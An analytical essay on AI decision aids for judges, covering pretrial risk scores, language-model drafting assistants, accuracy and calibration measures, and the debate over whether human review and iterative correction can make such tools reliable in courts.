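# AI as a supervised decision aid for judges, and whether correcting its failures can make it reliable

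## What a judicial decision aid is and how it is built from past cases

A judicial decision aid is software that gives a judge a score, a suggestion, research or a draft, and leaves the ruling to the judge. American courts mostly use such software to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. Elsewhere the uses are broader. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Chinese courts that use software to find similar cases and draft judgments, and Brazilian courts that are building their own text-writing systems for the core work of judging. All of these tools draw on past cases, but they use quite different information from those cases.

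In a hypothetical bail hearing, a judge sees a 22-year-old man whom police arrested the night before for stealing a car. An earlier charge against him is still open, he has one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date last year. The judge must decide whether to release him before trial and on what conditions. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021), which defends the use of scores at this stage, says this decision usually takes a few minutes. A tool could give the judge two or three numbers that summarize how people with similar records behaved after release.

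A company asks another judge to dismiss a contract suit because the other side filed it too late. The ruling doesn't depend on anyone's future conduct. This judge could use a list of earlier rulings on the same deadline, a summary of the two briefs, an estimate of how often courts grant such motions, or a draft order.

### Risk scores

A risk score is a number, computed from recorded facts, that estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again or to miss court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use before trial, is a good example because its maker publishes the whole formula.

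To build such a score, developers use past cases. For each person a court released, they record facts known at the time (age, open charges, convictions) and what the person did afterwards. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the data collected for the PSA covered 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) puts the number used to build the tool at about 750,000. The researchers kept the nine factors that best predicted the outcomes. These do not include race, ethnicity or geography.

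Next comes the fitting of weights. The usual method is logistic regression, which assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where p is the probability of, say, a missed hearing, each x is a recorded fact (1 if a charge is pending, 0 if not) and each b is a weight. A computer searches for the weights that make the outcomes in the files as probable as possible. Raising the constant e to the power b turns a weight into an odds ratio: the factor by which the odds p / (1 − p) go up when the fact is present. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, the PSA's points appear to be odds ratios from a regression of this kind, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

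The points, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists them, fit on a single page. (The organization supports courts that use the tool.)

| Recorded fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offense is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
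| Charge pending at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court in past two years: once / more often | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed court more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
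| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The man in the car-theft case gets 4 points for the risk of missing court (1 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor conviction, and 2 for missing court last year). He gets 7 points for the risk of a new arrest (2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor conviction, and 1 for missing court). He gets 2 points for the risk of a new violent arrest.

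The software then converts points into bands from 1 to 6. His 4 points for missing court put him in band 4, and his 7 points for a new arrest put him in band 5. He has no "violence flag" because that appears only at 4 or more points for violence. The developers made the bands coarse on purpose. For example, they put three and four points for missing court in the same band because they saw no discernible difference in outcomes between the two groups (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026, *Evidence to Move Forward*).

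The score depends on rules for what counts as a recorded fact, and these rules are more intricate than the arithmetic. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) excludes juvenile records and anything the person says in an interview. It counts convictions by charge, so convictions on two violent charges from one incident count as two. It uses the person's age at arrest, not at the time of the offense. If the police had taken a few months longer to find the car thief, and he had turned 23 in the meantime, he would have 5 points for a new arrest and be in band 4.

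To turn a band into a recommendation, each court system draws up its own matrix that pairs the scores with release conditions. In Multnomah County, Oregon, the matrix ranges from release with no reporting to weekly phone calls and possibly a monthly in-person visit. Lovins and Magnuson report that judges there use the scores to set the intensity of monitoring, not to decide on detention. The county also keeps the violence flag off the judge's report because other jurisdictions have found it unreliable.

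Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most deployed risk tools are simple statistical formulas. COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker discloses little about it, also seems to be close to an additive formula, judging from outside reconstructions. The two reviewers could identify only one learned model in use, a "random forest" (a large set of decision trees) at Pennsylvania's parole board. In a learned model, an algorithm works out the shape of the formula from the data. Such models are probably rare partly because risk tools use few and simple inputs. Learned models gain most from rich material such as images or text, and in simulations on crime data their advantage over older methods is mixed. They are also harder to inspect.

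### Predictors of rulings and sentences

For the motion to dismiss, a developer could instead collect a few thousand earlier motions that raised the same deadline. She would code each one for the kind of contract, the months between breach and filing, and whether the plaintiff claimed to have discovered the breach late. She would also record whether the court granted or denied the motion. An algorithm then tries many versions of a formula and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error. The developer checks that formula on rulings she held back. Given the new motion, the tool returns a probability that a court would grant it. A sentencing version works the same way but predicts months of imprisonment. Ferrari and colleagues describe these tools as looking for patterns in sentences, admissibility rulings and case dispositions, and generating recommendations from them.

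A predictor of rulings is built much like a risk score, but it is trained to predict something different. The PSA's developers trained it on whether people later returned to court and whether police arrested them again, while a predictor of rulings learns from what judges decided. If a court spent ten years punishing burglary harshly, an accurate predictor will suggest harsh sentences for burglary. Its accuracy measures agreement with that court, so it would be just as high if the sentences had been unjust. Training on later events avoids this problem but leaves a gap in the data, because those events can be observed only for people whom judges released (the selective labels problem).

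### Language-model assistants

A language-model assistant answers questions and writes text using a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of writing to continue a text word by word. On its own, such a model can cite a case that no court ever decided. A statement or citation with no basis in any source is usually called a hallucination.

Developers use retrieval-augmented generation to tie answers to real documents. They split statutes, rulings and perhaps the case file into passages and index them. When a judge asks, for example, how courts have treated late filing under a certain kind of contract, the system searches for the passages that best match the question. It gives them to the language model along with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer or a draft order. Errors can occur if the search misses the controlling case or the model misstates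 a passage it was given.

Ferrari and colleagues list summarizing, drafting and finding weak points in an argument among the uses. Such help is clearly attractive in courts where judges repeatedly write nearly identical judgments. Judges in Pakistan have tried an assistant also called JudgeGPT. A risk score can be checked against whether the defendant came to court, but there is no such plain test for an assistant's work because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, the legal correctness of an opinion is intrinsically hard to measure. Most of the accuracy figures in this field therefore concern risk scores.

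### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose a tool sorts 100 invented defendants into three bands, a court releases all of them, and a year later the results are in.

| Band | People | Chance of new arrest, by the tool | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 10% | 4 | 36 |
| Medium | 40 | 20% | 8 | 32 |
| High | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| All | 100 | – | 20 | 80 |

The most common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person with a new arrest above a randomly chosen person without one, with a tie counting as half. The 20 people with a new arrest and the 80 without form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. The tool ranks 832 pairs correctly and ties on 496, so its AUC is (832 + 248) / 1,600 = 0.675. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

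Calibration is how closely a tool's stated chances match what happened. It is perfect in the table, where new arrests occurred at the stated rates of 10% in the low band, 20% in the medium and 40% in the high. If the tool had instead put the chances at 20%, 40% and 80%, it would have predicted twice as many arrests as occurred. Its ranking, and so its AUC, would be the same, so a judge who read only the AUC could not detect the error.

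Counting false positives and false negatives requires a cut-off. If the court treats "high" as a prediction of a new arrest, the 12 people in that band who were not arrested again are false positives, and the 12 people in the lower bands who were are false negatives. Lowering the cut-off to include the medium band gives 44 false positives and 4 false negatives. No statistic can determine which cut-off is right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call the choice normative, because it means weighing needless restrictions on some people against crimes by others. Plain accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor guide here. With the cut-off at "high", the tool predicts correctly for 76 people out of 100, while a rule that predicts no new arrests at all does so for 80.

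Real tools score about as well as the invented one. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in independent studies with more than 500 people. The pretrial reviewers call their results "good to excellent" and Fazel and colleagues call theirs poor to moderate, but the pretrial range lies within the sentencing range, so the AUCs are a better basis for comparison than these labels.

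There is little evidence on calibration. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues collected reported it. Both concerned Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending, and in one the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. Most of the studies also did not report the rates of false positives and negatives, even though a false positive at sentencing can mean time in prison.

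Severson and colleagues found that in 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico districts, 90% of the people in the PSA's lowest risk band for missing court appeared as required, compared with 48.5% in its highest. A judge could use this large difference between groups, but the score cannot show whether a particular defendant in the highest band will be among the roughly half who appear.

### Supervision, failures and faults

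Supervision means that a judge reviews each of the tool's outputs and may accept, change or reject it. An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. For example, if the matrix recommends weekly phone calls for the car-theft defendant and the judge releases him with no conditions, she has overridden it, perhaps for a good reason that no database records.

How much a judge can review depends on what the aid shows. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) obliges courts to show the result for each of the nine factors and to report the three scores separately. It also forbids staff to calculate scores by hand, because people make mistakes. When the factors are shown, a defense lawyer can object that a hearing recorded as missed never took place.

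A failure is a wrong output in a particular case, and a fault is the defect in data, code, weights or instructions that causes failures. For example, the PSA's rules don't count a missed hearing if the person was in jail at the time. If a programmer forgot to build in that exclusion, the omission would be the fault, and each score that came out too high because of it would be a failure. One fault can cause hundreds of failures or, if the situation is rare, none for years.

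It is hard to tell when a risk score is wrong. If the tool gives 40 people a 10% chance of a new arrest and police arrest four of them, the judges in those four cases will feel that the tool failed, even though its estimate was exactly right. A single bad outcome does not show that the score was wrong or that the tool has a fault. It takes many cases to show that a range of scores is inaccurate. A fake citation in a draft order is much easier to identify, because checking the case reports is enough.

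A correction cycle is one round of recording failures, finding the faults, changing the system by hand, testing it and releasing a new version. For a points table, the change may be a single digit, and anyone can work out whose scores it changes. For a language-model assistant, the maintainers can rewrite the instructions, fix the document collection or adjust the search, but the model has far too many weights to edit one at a time. A proper test of the new version includes revalidation, which means testing it on people or cases that nobody used to build the tool. The aim is to improve reliability, the probability that the tool gives an acceptable output on the next case of the kind it is used for.

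### Three separate questions

Even a reliable tool might not improve the quality of rulings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people tend to conflate when arguing about these tools: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better when they have it.

In their notation, the tool's prediction is f(X), where X is the recorded information. The judge's is g(X, U, ε), where U is what the judge can see but the database lacks, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner, that sways the judge without carrying much information. The judge therefore has more information than the tool but is also more easily distracted, and which effect is larger has to be measured. Predictive accuracy compares f(X) with what happened. Finding out whether the tool outperforms judges requires comparing f(X)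 with g(X, U, ε), which is difficult because courts record decisions but not the predictions behind them. Sentences also reflect deterrence and retribution, so they don't directly reveal the judge's prediction.

The last question compares the decisions judges make alone with those they make using the tool. Good answers to the other two questions don't settle it. A tool can predict well above chance and still do worse than the judge. It can also outperform her when each works alone, yet fail to improve her decisions because she ignores it or overrides it in the wrong cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi borrow a comparison with drug testing. Measuring predictive accuracy corresponds to the early trials for basic safety, and comparing the tool with judges corresponds to a mid-sized trial against the current treatment. Studying judges as they use the tool corresponds to the large trial that measures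 whether patients get better. An AUC of 0.7 is a measure of predictive accuracy, so it belongs to the first stage.

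## The case for starting under supervision and improving the tool as it fails

A court could wait for the large trial before letting its judges use a decision aid. Supporters of a gradual start think it should begin sooner, with a judge reviewing every output, and improve the tool as it fails. Their argument has five steps:

1. Judges who work without tools are slow, and they decide similar cases differently.
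2. For some tasks, a judge can check the tool's output.
3. A judge who reviews every output limits the harm an error can do.
4. When someone records a failure, the maintainers can trace it to a fault and repair it.
5. Courts may therefore give the tool more to do as its record improves.

The last step of this argument comes mainly from legal writers and Robert Buckland, a former British justice secretary. Judges who have talked to the press about using these tools do not go that far.

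### Why unaided judging is a low bar

Asylum grant rates vary widely among judges in the same American immigration court. In San Francisco, one judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. In New York City, the rates ranged from 92.4% to 2.6%. These figures cover six years of decisions and come from TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). TRAC is a nonprofit project that publishes each immigration judge's record.

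Outcomes may differ between two cities only because different people apply there, but within a single court, the government says it assigns cases at random. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) explains that judges who each decide enough randomly assigned cases should get about the same share of strong claims. If the two San Francisco judges had equivalent caseloads, at least 92 of every 100 applicants would have got a different result from the other judge.

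Typical judges are closer together than that. The figures compare the two extremes among San Francisco's 50 judges in the 2024 edition. Among Seattle's eight judges, the range was only 17 points. Some judges also have specialized dockets, so their cases aren't a random draw. The rates also combine years in which policy changed. In June 2026, judges denied 94% of asylum cases, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the start, by an average of 33 percentage points. A judge who joined late would therefore look harsher than an equally strict colleague who left early. Even so, these factors seem unlikely to produce a gap of 92 points.

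Experiments support the same conclusion. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whose *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) takes the gradual argument further than most, cites work by Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie. They found that judges' feelings about the litigants often affected their decisions, even in ways the legal rules did not authorize.

Delay is another reason to start. In *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System* (Buckland, 2025), the former minister puts the backlog of the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, at more than 70,000 cases, up from about 45,000 before the pandemic. Witnesses can wait several years to testify, and their evidence gets worse in the meantime. The American asylum backlog is far larger, with 2,403,889 applications pending after the first quarter of fiscal 2026, up from 410,896 in 2016,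 according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Total Asylum Applications*.

I think these numbers establish the first step, but they show only that the existing standard is low, not that any particular tool meets it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that comparisons between algorithms and human predictions have given mixed results. Software is also not the only remedy for inconsistency. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) found that an applicant's chances depended strongly on the judge's gender and earlier career, and recommended more training and stronger appellate review. TRAC notes that immigration courts appeared to narrow the differences for a while through their own concerted effort, but that such gains can fade when attention shifts.

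### Outputs a judge can check

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, usually starts preparing for a hearing by giving the filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline of the case and of the parties' claims. He told Daniel Wu of the Washington Post, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, that his law clerks would need 30 minutes to an hour to produce the timeline. Rodriguez calls the tool "just an extra set of eyes" and also does his own preparation.

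A timeline is a good candidate for supervision because a judge can compare each date with the filings much faster than she could compile the list. In other tasks, a judge can easily check what the tool returns but not what it misses. In a hypothetical age discrimination case, Rodriguez would upload all the evidence and ask for statements that appear discriminatory. He could read each statement the tool returned and reject the harmless ones, but he couldn't tell what it missed without reading the rest of the evidence himself. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, has the same problem when she asks her tool for the controlling authorities on a subject. Links let her confirm that a case exists and supports the point, but they don't show her cases the tool failed to find.

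Checking an AI's output is easiest for a judge who already knows the answer. *"Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) reports that the English judge Colin Birss once asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law he was about to write a paragraph on, put the result in his judgment, and found it "jolly useful." This is probably the safest way to use a language-model assistant, but the benefit is limited because the judge still has to learn the law and is spared only the writing.

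Vendors try to make checking easier. Shlomo Klapper, chief executive of the company that sells the assistant Learned Hand to courts, says the tool compares every sentence of a draft order with the cases cited and gives the judge links to them. He has an obvious interest in the claim, but his time as a law clerk is a good example of how hard it can be to find time to read. He left cases on his desk for nearly a year because he never had five free hours to read the motions. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reports both points.

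### How review limits harm

Rodriguez sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only in an area of law he knows well and only after he has decided the case. Jessner and Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit, also told Wu that they decide first. A bad draft can then contain errors in wording or citations, but it can't have led the judge to the wrong result.

Reading the draft first is riskier because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A Los Angeles judge, who spoke anonymously and has not used Learned Hand, told the Los Angeles Times that an AI's tentative decision would become a psychological "reference point" even for a judge who didn't adopt it. Supporters of gradual adoption can answer this by requiring judges to write down a result before opening the draft. That rule would take little effort to introduce, but courts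 would lose some of the time savings they want, because judges would have to study each case before getting help with it.

People other than the judge can also catch AI errors. In 2025, two federal judges issued documents with nonexistent citations and false quotations after a clerk and an intern had used AI. Lawyers in the cases spotted the mistakes, and the judges corrected them, as Wu reports. A supporter could fairly say that open courts provide a second check, and the right to appeal provides a third. But lawyers can catch only errors that are visible in the ruling, and a person without a lawyer may not catch even those.

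### Recording failures and repairing faults

Patterson's court is testing AI tools on both old and active cases. Old cases are appealing to start with because a wrong output harms nobody and the court can compare the output with its own ruling.

Software also permits a test that nobody can reliably run on a human judge, who would remember having already decided the case. Volokh proposes giving a program the same case twice, changing only a witness's race or sex, and clearing its memory of the first version before it decides the second. If the results differ and the program can't justify the difference to the evaluators, its makers change it and test it again. This is the strongest argument for the fourth step, because the test can reveal a failure that no single ruling would show. It doesn't guarantee that the makers can find the fault or remove it without creating another.

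Buckland would add routine checks on live cases, with human judges reviewing a random sample of a system's decisions whether or not anyone had appealed. The system could learn from their feedback, but a panel of legal experts would have to test and approve any significant change. He would also let defendants choose between a human and an AI-assisted procedure, then compare the outcomes to improve the system. That comparison would be flawed because people who choose the faster procedure may have simpler cases or be more likely to plead guilty. Assigning willing defendants to a procedure by lottery would make the comparison fairer.

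All of this depends on an institution admitting its failures, and Buckland's own example shows the harm done when it doesn't. The British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which had bugs. The Post Office's leaders insisted that nothing was wrong with the system and blamed its many failures on dishonest branch managers. Prosecutors then used records that should have led to repairs as evidence against the managers. Courts, which had for years accepted computer output without further testing, convicted them of theft, fraud and false accounting. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions.

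### The comparison with a law clerk

Judges already sign text that other people have drafted. A law clerk, usually a recent graduate, researches a question and writes a draft. The judge marks the errors, the clerk improves, and after some months the judge may read the drafts more quickly. When Los Angeles County began testing the AI tool Learned Hand, the court's spokesman, Rob Oftring, compared it to the research attorneys and clerks who have long helped judges with summaries, research and drafting without taking over their decisions. The legal writer David Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, adds that a judge can use AI as a sounding board, much as judges ask their clerks for views before a sentencing.

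The comparison describes the workflow fairly and answers the objection that a judge must write every word herself. It is weaker as an argument that correcting the tool's failures will make it reliable.

Suppose a clerk applies the wrong filing deadline in the contract suit. If the judge asks why, the clerk might say that she read the old version of the statute, which identifies the mistake and suggests where else to look for it. An assistant can give an equally plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Volokh concedes this about AI judges and replies that human judges often can't tell why they reached a decision either. His reply may be good enough for someone who wants to know whether a ruling is sound, but it doesn't help a maintainer find the fault.

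The other weakness is scale. A clerk's misunderstanding affects one judge's cases for a year or two, while a fault in a shared tool can cause the same failure in thousands of cases before anyone notices. Volokh himself warns that one program might handle all the cases in a jurisdiction, which would make it a much more valuable target for hackers than any single judge. Repairs spread just as widely. Correcting a deadline in the tool fixes it in every courtroom, rather than for one clerk, though it doesn't reopen the cases already decided.

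Los Angeles County District Attorney Nathan Hochman says a clerk's tentative answer already has a great influence on a judge who hasn't yet formed a view. If he is right, relying on clerks, which supporters cite as a safe precedent, has the same problem as AI.

### Volokh's proposal to judge an AI by its output

Volokh thinks courts should judge a program by the quality of its opinions, not by whether it reasons like a person. His John Henry test is named after the railroad worker in an American folk story who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average human performers complete the same ten tasks. A panel of perhaps ten experts then rates the work without knowing who produced it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer, because that is who it would replace.

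For legal opinions, he would measure success by persuasion. Let R be the set of possible results in a case, M(r) the most persuasive opinion the program can write for result r, and P the program's estimate of how persuasive an opinion is. The program chooses the result

r* = argmax P(M(r)), for r in R

In the contract suit, the AI would write the best opinions it could for dismissing the case and for letting it proceed, then submit whichever scored higher. Volokh prefers to judge opinions by persuasiveness rather than correctness because experts disagree about what is correct, and because a panel member who is truly persuaded by an opinion believes its result is right. He proposes a different test for fact-finding, using recorded testimony from cases where the organizers know the truth.

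Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, rejects the approach. He argues that a valid judicial decision has to rest on the proper kind of reasons, and that even a system that accurately predicted what a good judge would decide would be relying on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. He and Volokh disagree about whether a ruling's reasons must have produced the result or need only justify it. A losing party can test a justification on appeal whether or not it produced the result, which favors Volokh. But reasons that played no part in the decision are a poor guide to what the program will do in the next case.

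If judges in one building grant asylum at rates of 5% and 97%, a panel of retired judges may disagree just as much about which opinions persuade them. Whether the program passed could then depend on who sat on the panel. Volokh answers that someone always has to pick evaluators they trust, even for human judges. That is true, but the test would then have some of the same inconsistency that made AI attractive.

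### Permanent aid or growing authority

The modest version of the gradual argument keeps the tool an aid permanently. Rodriguez, Patterson and the Los Angeles court describe their use this way. So does Klapper, who calls his product a "judicial sous chef" and says no technology company should make consequential decisions for the public. In 2026, after a district judge discussed his use of AI with a newspaper, a federal appeals court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment," as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports. Under this version, a better record might justify using the tool for more kinds of research and drafting, but the judge would still review everything.

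The ambitious version of this approach would relax supervision as the tool becomes more reliable. On a small scale, Lat suggests that courts could try AI rulings in minor cases if all the parties consent, perhaps with an appeal to a human judge. He would gladly have taken his own traffic ticket to a "judge-bot." Buckland expects AI to reach general human ability within a decade. He would start with pilots on low-stakes cases, with human oversight at every stage, and sort cases into four tiers.

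| Tier | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A human, with full oversight of the case | Serious crime, constitutional challenges, vulnerable people |
| 1 | A human, with AI research and analysis | Moderate offenses, larger civil claims, employment disputes |
| 2 | AI, under human oversight | Minor traffic cases, small claims |
| 3 | AI, with a right to human review | Uncontested parking fines, automatic penalties |

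A case can move back up. If a defendant's statement in a small traffic case suggests a mental health problem, the system should send the case to tier 0. This is difficult because the system has to recognize the cases it can't handle, and a case it misclassifies as routine may never reach a human.

Volokh goes furthest, proposing to start with AI court interpreters and assistants that draft opinions, let private parties try AI arbitration, and eventually promote a reliable assistant to judge, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. A senior lawyer checks each piece of an associate's work until the promotion, when one overall verdict on the associate's judgment replaces those checks. Making an AI a judge would require constitutional changes in the United States, and Volokh called his article "unusually speculative" when he announced it on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy.

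Volokh's evidence for promoting the assistant would come partly from supervised use, if human judges found that they almost never needed to revise its work. But judges might also leave drafts alone because they are too busy to read them closely, and the record of revisions would look the same. The ambitious version therefore needs his blind panel, whose members would have to read the opinions without knowing which ones a court had already accepted.

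## The case against relying on supervision and later repair

Opponents of the gradual plan can accept that courts are slow and judges disagree. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that AI could save judges time on repetitive civil motions, but he called using it to generate rulings "problematic." Critics like him doubt that a judge's review and later repairs can make up for a faulty tool. Their objections concern the reasons behind a ruling, the influence of an early draft, the weakness of human review, and the people harmed by the tool's mistakes.

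### A ruling needs reasons that someone holds

In *Interacting with AI at Work*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) report on three focus groups with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. One participant said judges are personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name. Another, discussing decisions to take children from their families, thought people might want a human judge "as a matter of principle" even if AI did the job better. A third valued the trial itself because it lets the loser feel that he had a fair hearing and that he understands why he lost.

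One judge, however, thought human involvement did harm in most minor sentencing because it lets in each judge's subjective preferences. Another could imagine AI resolving many of the million and a half small money claims that people file each year. Twelve judges, half of them from the two highest courts, can't represent the whole judiciary. Most of the Supreme Court judges write their own judgments and want to continue, so they have less use for a drafting tool than a busy trial judge does.

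Ebrahimi Afrouzi supports the point of principle with a thought experiment about a "syntax monster" that can predict from patterns in legal texts, word for word, what a human judge would write in any case. The monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, its only honest answer is that certain words tend to follow others. A missed lunch might explain a judge's harsh sentence in the same way, but neither explanation is a reason for the result. The monster's written opinion would contain good legal reasons, but they would have played no part in the decision.

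He adds that the monster could take over an economist's market forecasts without any such loss, because those rest on correlations anyway. By that reasoning, his objection mostly doesn't apply to risk scores. In the car-theft case, the law makes the risk of missing court relevant, the score estimates that risk, and the judge decides whether it justifies weekly phone calls. His objection applies more strongly to a system that predicts rulings. If courts grant 70% of similar motions, that isn't a reason to grant this one, though it may prompt a judge to look for something she has missed.

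In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2023) argues that people have reason to choose their own life partner even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better, so how someone reaches a decision can matter as well as what they decide. He thinks the rule of law mainly serves people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, and he doubts that a decision-maker without that capacity can fully respect it in others. He accepts that these considerations don't settle whether courts should use AI in a given setting.

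Both philosophers are writing about AI that replaces judges, so one could reply that an aid leaves a judge in place to hold the reasons for a decision. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), the advisory committee for New York's courts concluded that a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. This seems right but incomplete. An appellate judge who joins a colleague's opinion didn't write it, but the reasons become hers when she has thought them through and agrees.

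Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that if a human judge has to review an AI's ruling from scratch, the AI's work was redundant, and that an overworked judge will be tempted just to affirm the ruling. The first claim is too strong when the AI only assists the judge. If the AI finds a case that would have taken her two hours to find, she can read it in ten minutes and still do all the judging herself. The second claim is a prediction about how judges behave, and it may well be correct.

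The law also doesn't require reasons for every decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) points out that American juries don't explain their verdicts and that a judge can grant a hearing with little or no explanation. But a judge must explain a criminal sentence, so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error. Brazil's constitution is stricter and makes unreasoned judicial decisions void, as *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) notes. These rules suggest using AI first for routine procedural orders, where the parties expect the least explanation. They give weaker support for automation itself, because jurors have reasons even when they don't state them.

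### A draft that arrives before the judge has a view

Hochman objects to AI-written tentative rulings because he expects a draft to sway a judge who reads it before analyzing the law, just as a clerk's proposed answer can.

A possible use in Los Angeles shows where this could do the most damage. California's Racial Justice Act lets prisoners challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was affected by racial bias. The news organization CalMatters reports that, according to a judge who was present, two leaders of the court's criminal branch told colleagues at a luncheon that Learned Hand could generate tentative decisions on whether to advance these petitions. The judge feared that courts would stick with the tool's first analysis. The court denies planning this use but confirmed that its contract would allow it.

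If a petition survives the first screening, the court can appoint a lawyer, order briefs and hold hearings. If the tool drafted a denial during that screening, the petitioner might have no lawyer to argue against it. In a civil case with lawyers on both sides, the judge would at least have read two opposing briefs.

Supporters can answer most of this by having the judge decide before she sees a draft, as the three judges Wu interviewed say they do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests using a model even later, to check whether a judge's finished decision is a plausible extension of the precedents. A model used this way can't anchor her first view, and it might catch a case she overlooked.

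But a rule about drafts doesn't cover everything that shapes a judge's view. In Riverside County, staff attorneys mainly use Learned Hand to write research memos that help judges reach their decisions. A judge there could make up her mind before opening any AI draft and still have formed her view from an AI-written memo. To work, the rule would have to cover memos too, or require the attorneys to read the filings and note their own answer before they consult the tool.

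Unaided judges don't start from a neutral position either. One of the judges in the British focus groups said that people searching through documents tend to look for support for the answer they already have in mind, and that an AI has no access to that answer. An early suggestion could therefore correct some first impressions as well as create others. Hochman is probably right that a draft has influence, but it could influence rulings without making them worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Most of that evidence concerns risk scores, and a number may influence a judge less than five pages of fluent argument for one side.

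### Human review as a weak safeguard

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore help governments justify adopting faulty tools, because officials can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the tool.

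One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and expected judges to use their discretion. Green considers this kind of reasoning circular, because courts adopt risk scores partly out of distrust in judges' unaided estimates and then rely on those same judges to notice when a score is wrong.

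A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the quality of review. Let e be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the judge catches and corrects, and f the share of good outputs that she changes for the worse. The share of wrong results after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, and the judge corrects half of its errors but wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs, then 7.7% of the final results are wrong. Her review lowers the error rate from 10% to 7.7%, a much smaller improvement than one might expect from having a judge review every output. Whether a court should use this tool depends on whether the same judge working alone would be wrong more often than 7.7% of the time.

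Workload tends to lower c. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest form of control, but one that becomes rubber-stamping as volume grows. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports a similar point by Green about the people who oversee Gmail's spam protection, who have many cases to review and little time. This is awkward for supporters of AI in courts, because the courts with the most reason to buy a tool are the most overloaded ones, which have the least time to check it.

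Review could also get worse over the years. Some of the British judges worried that junior colleagues who ask AI for model answers won't acquire the skills they need to criticize those answers. One said that browsing the original papers turns up things that don't fit, which a judge who reads only summaries would miss. Today's judges learned to work without these tools, so their success in a pilot may be little evidence that the next generation would review AI's work well.

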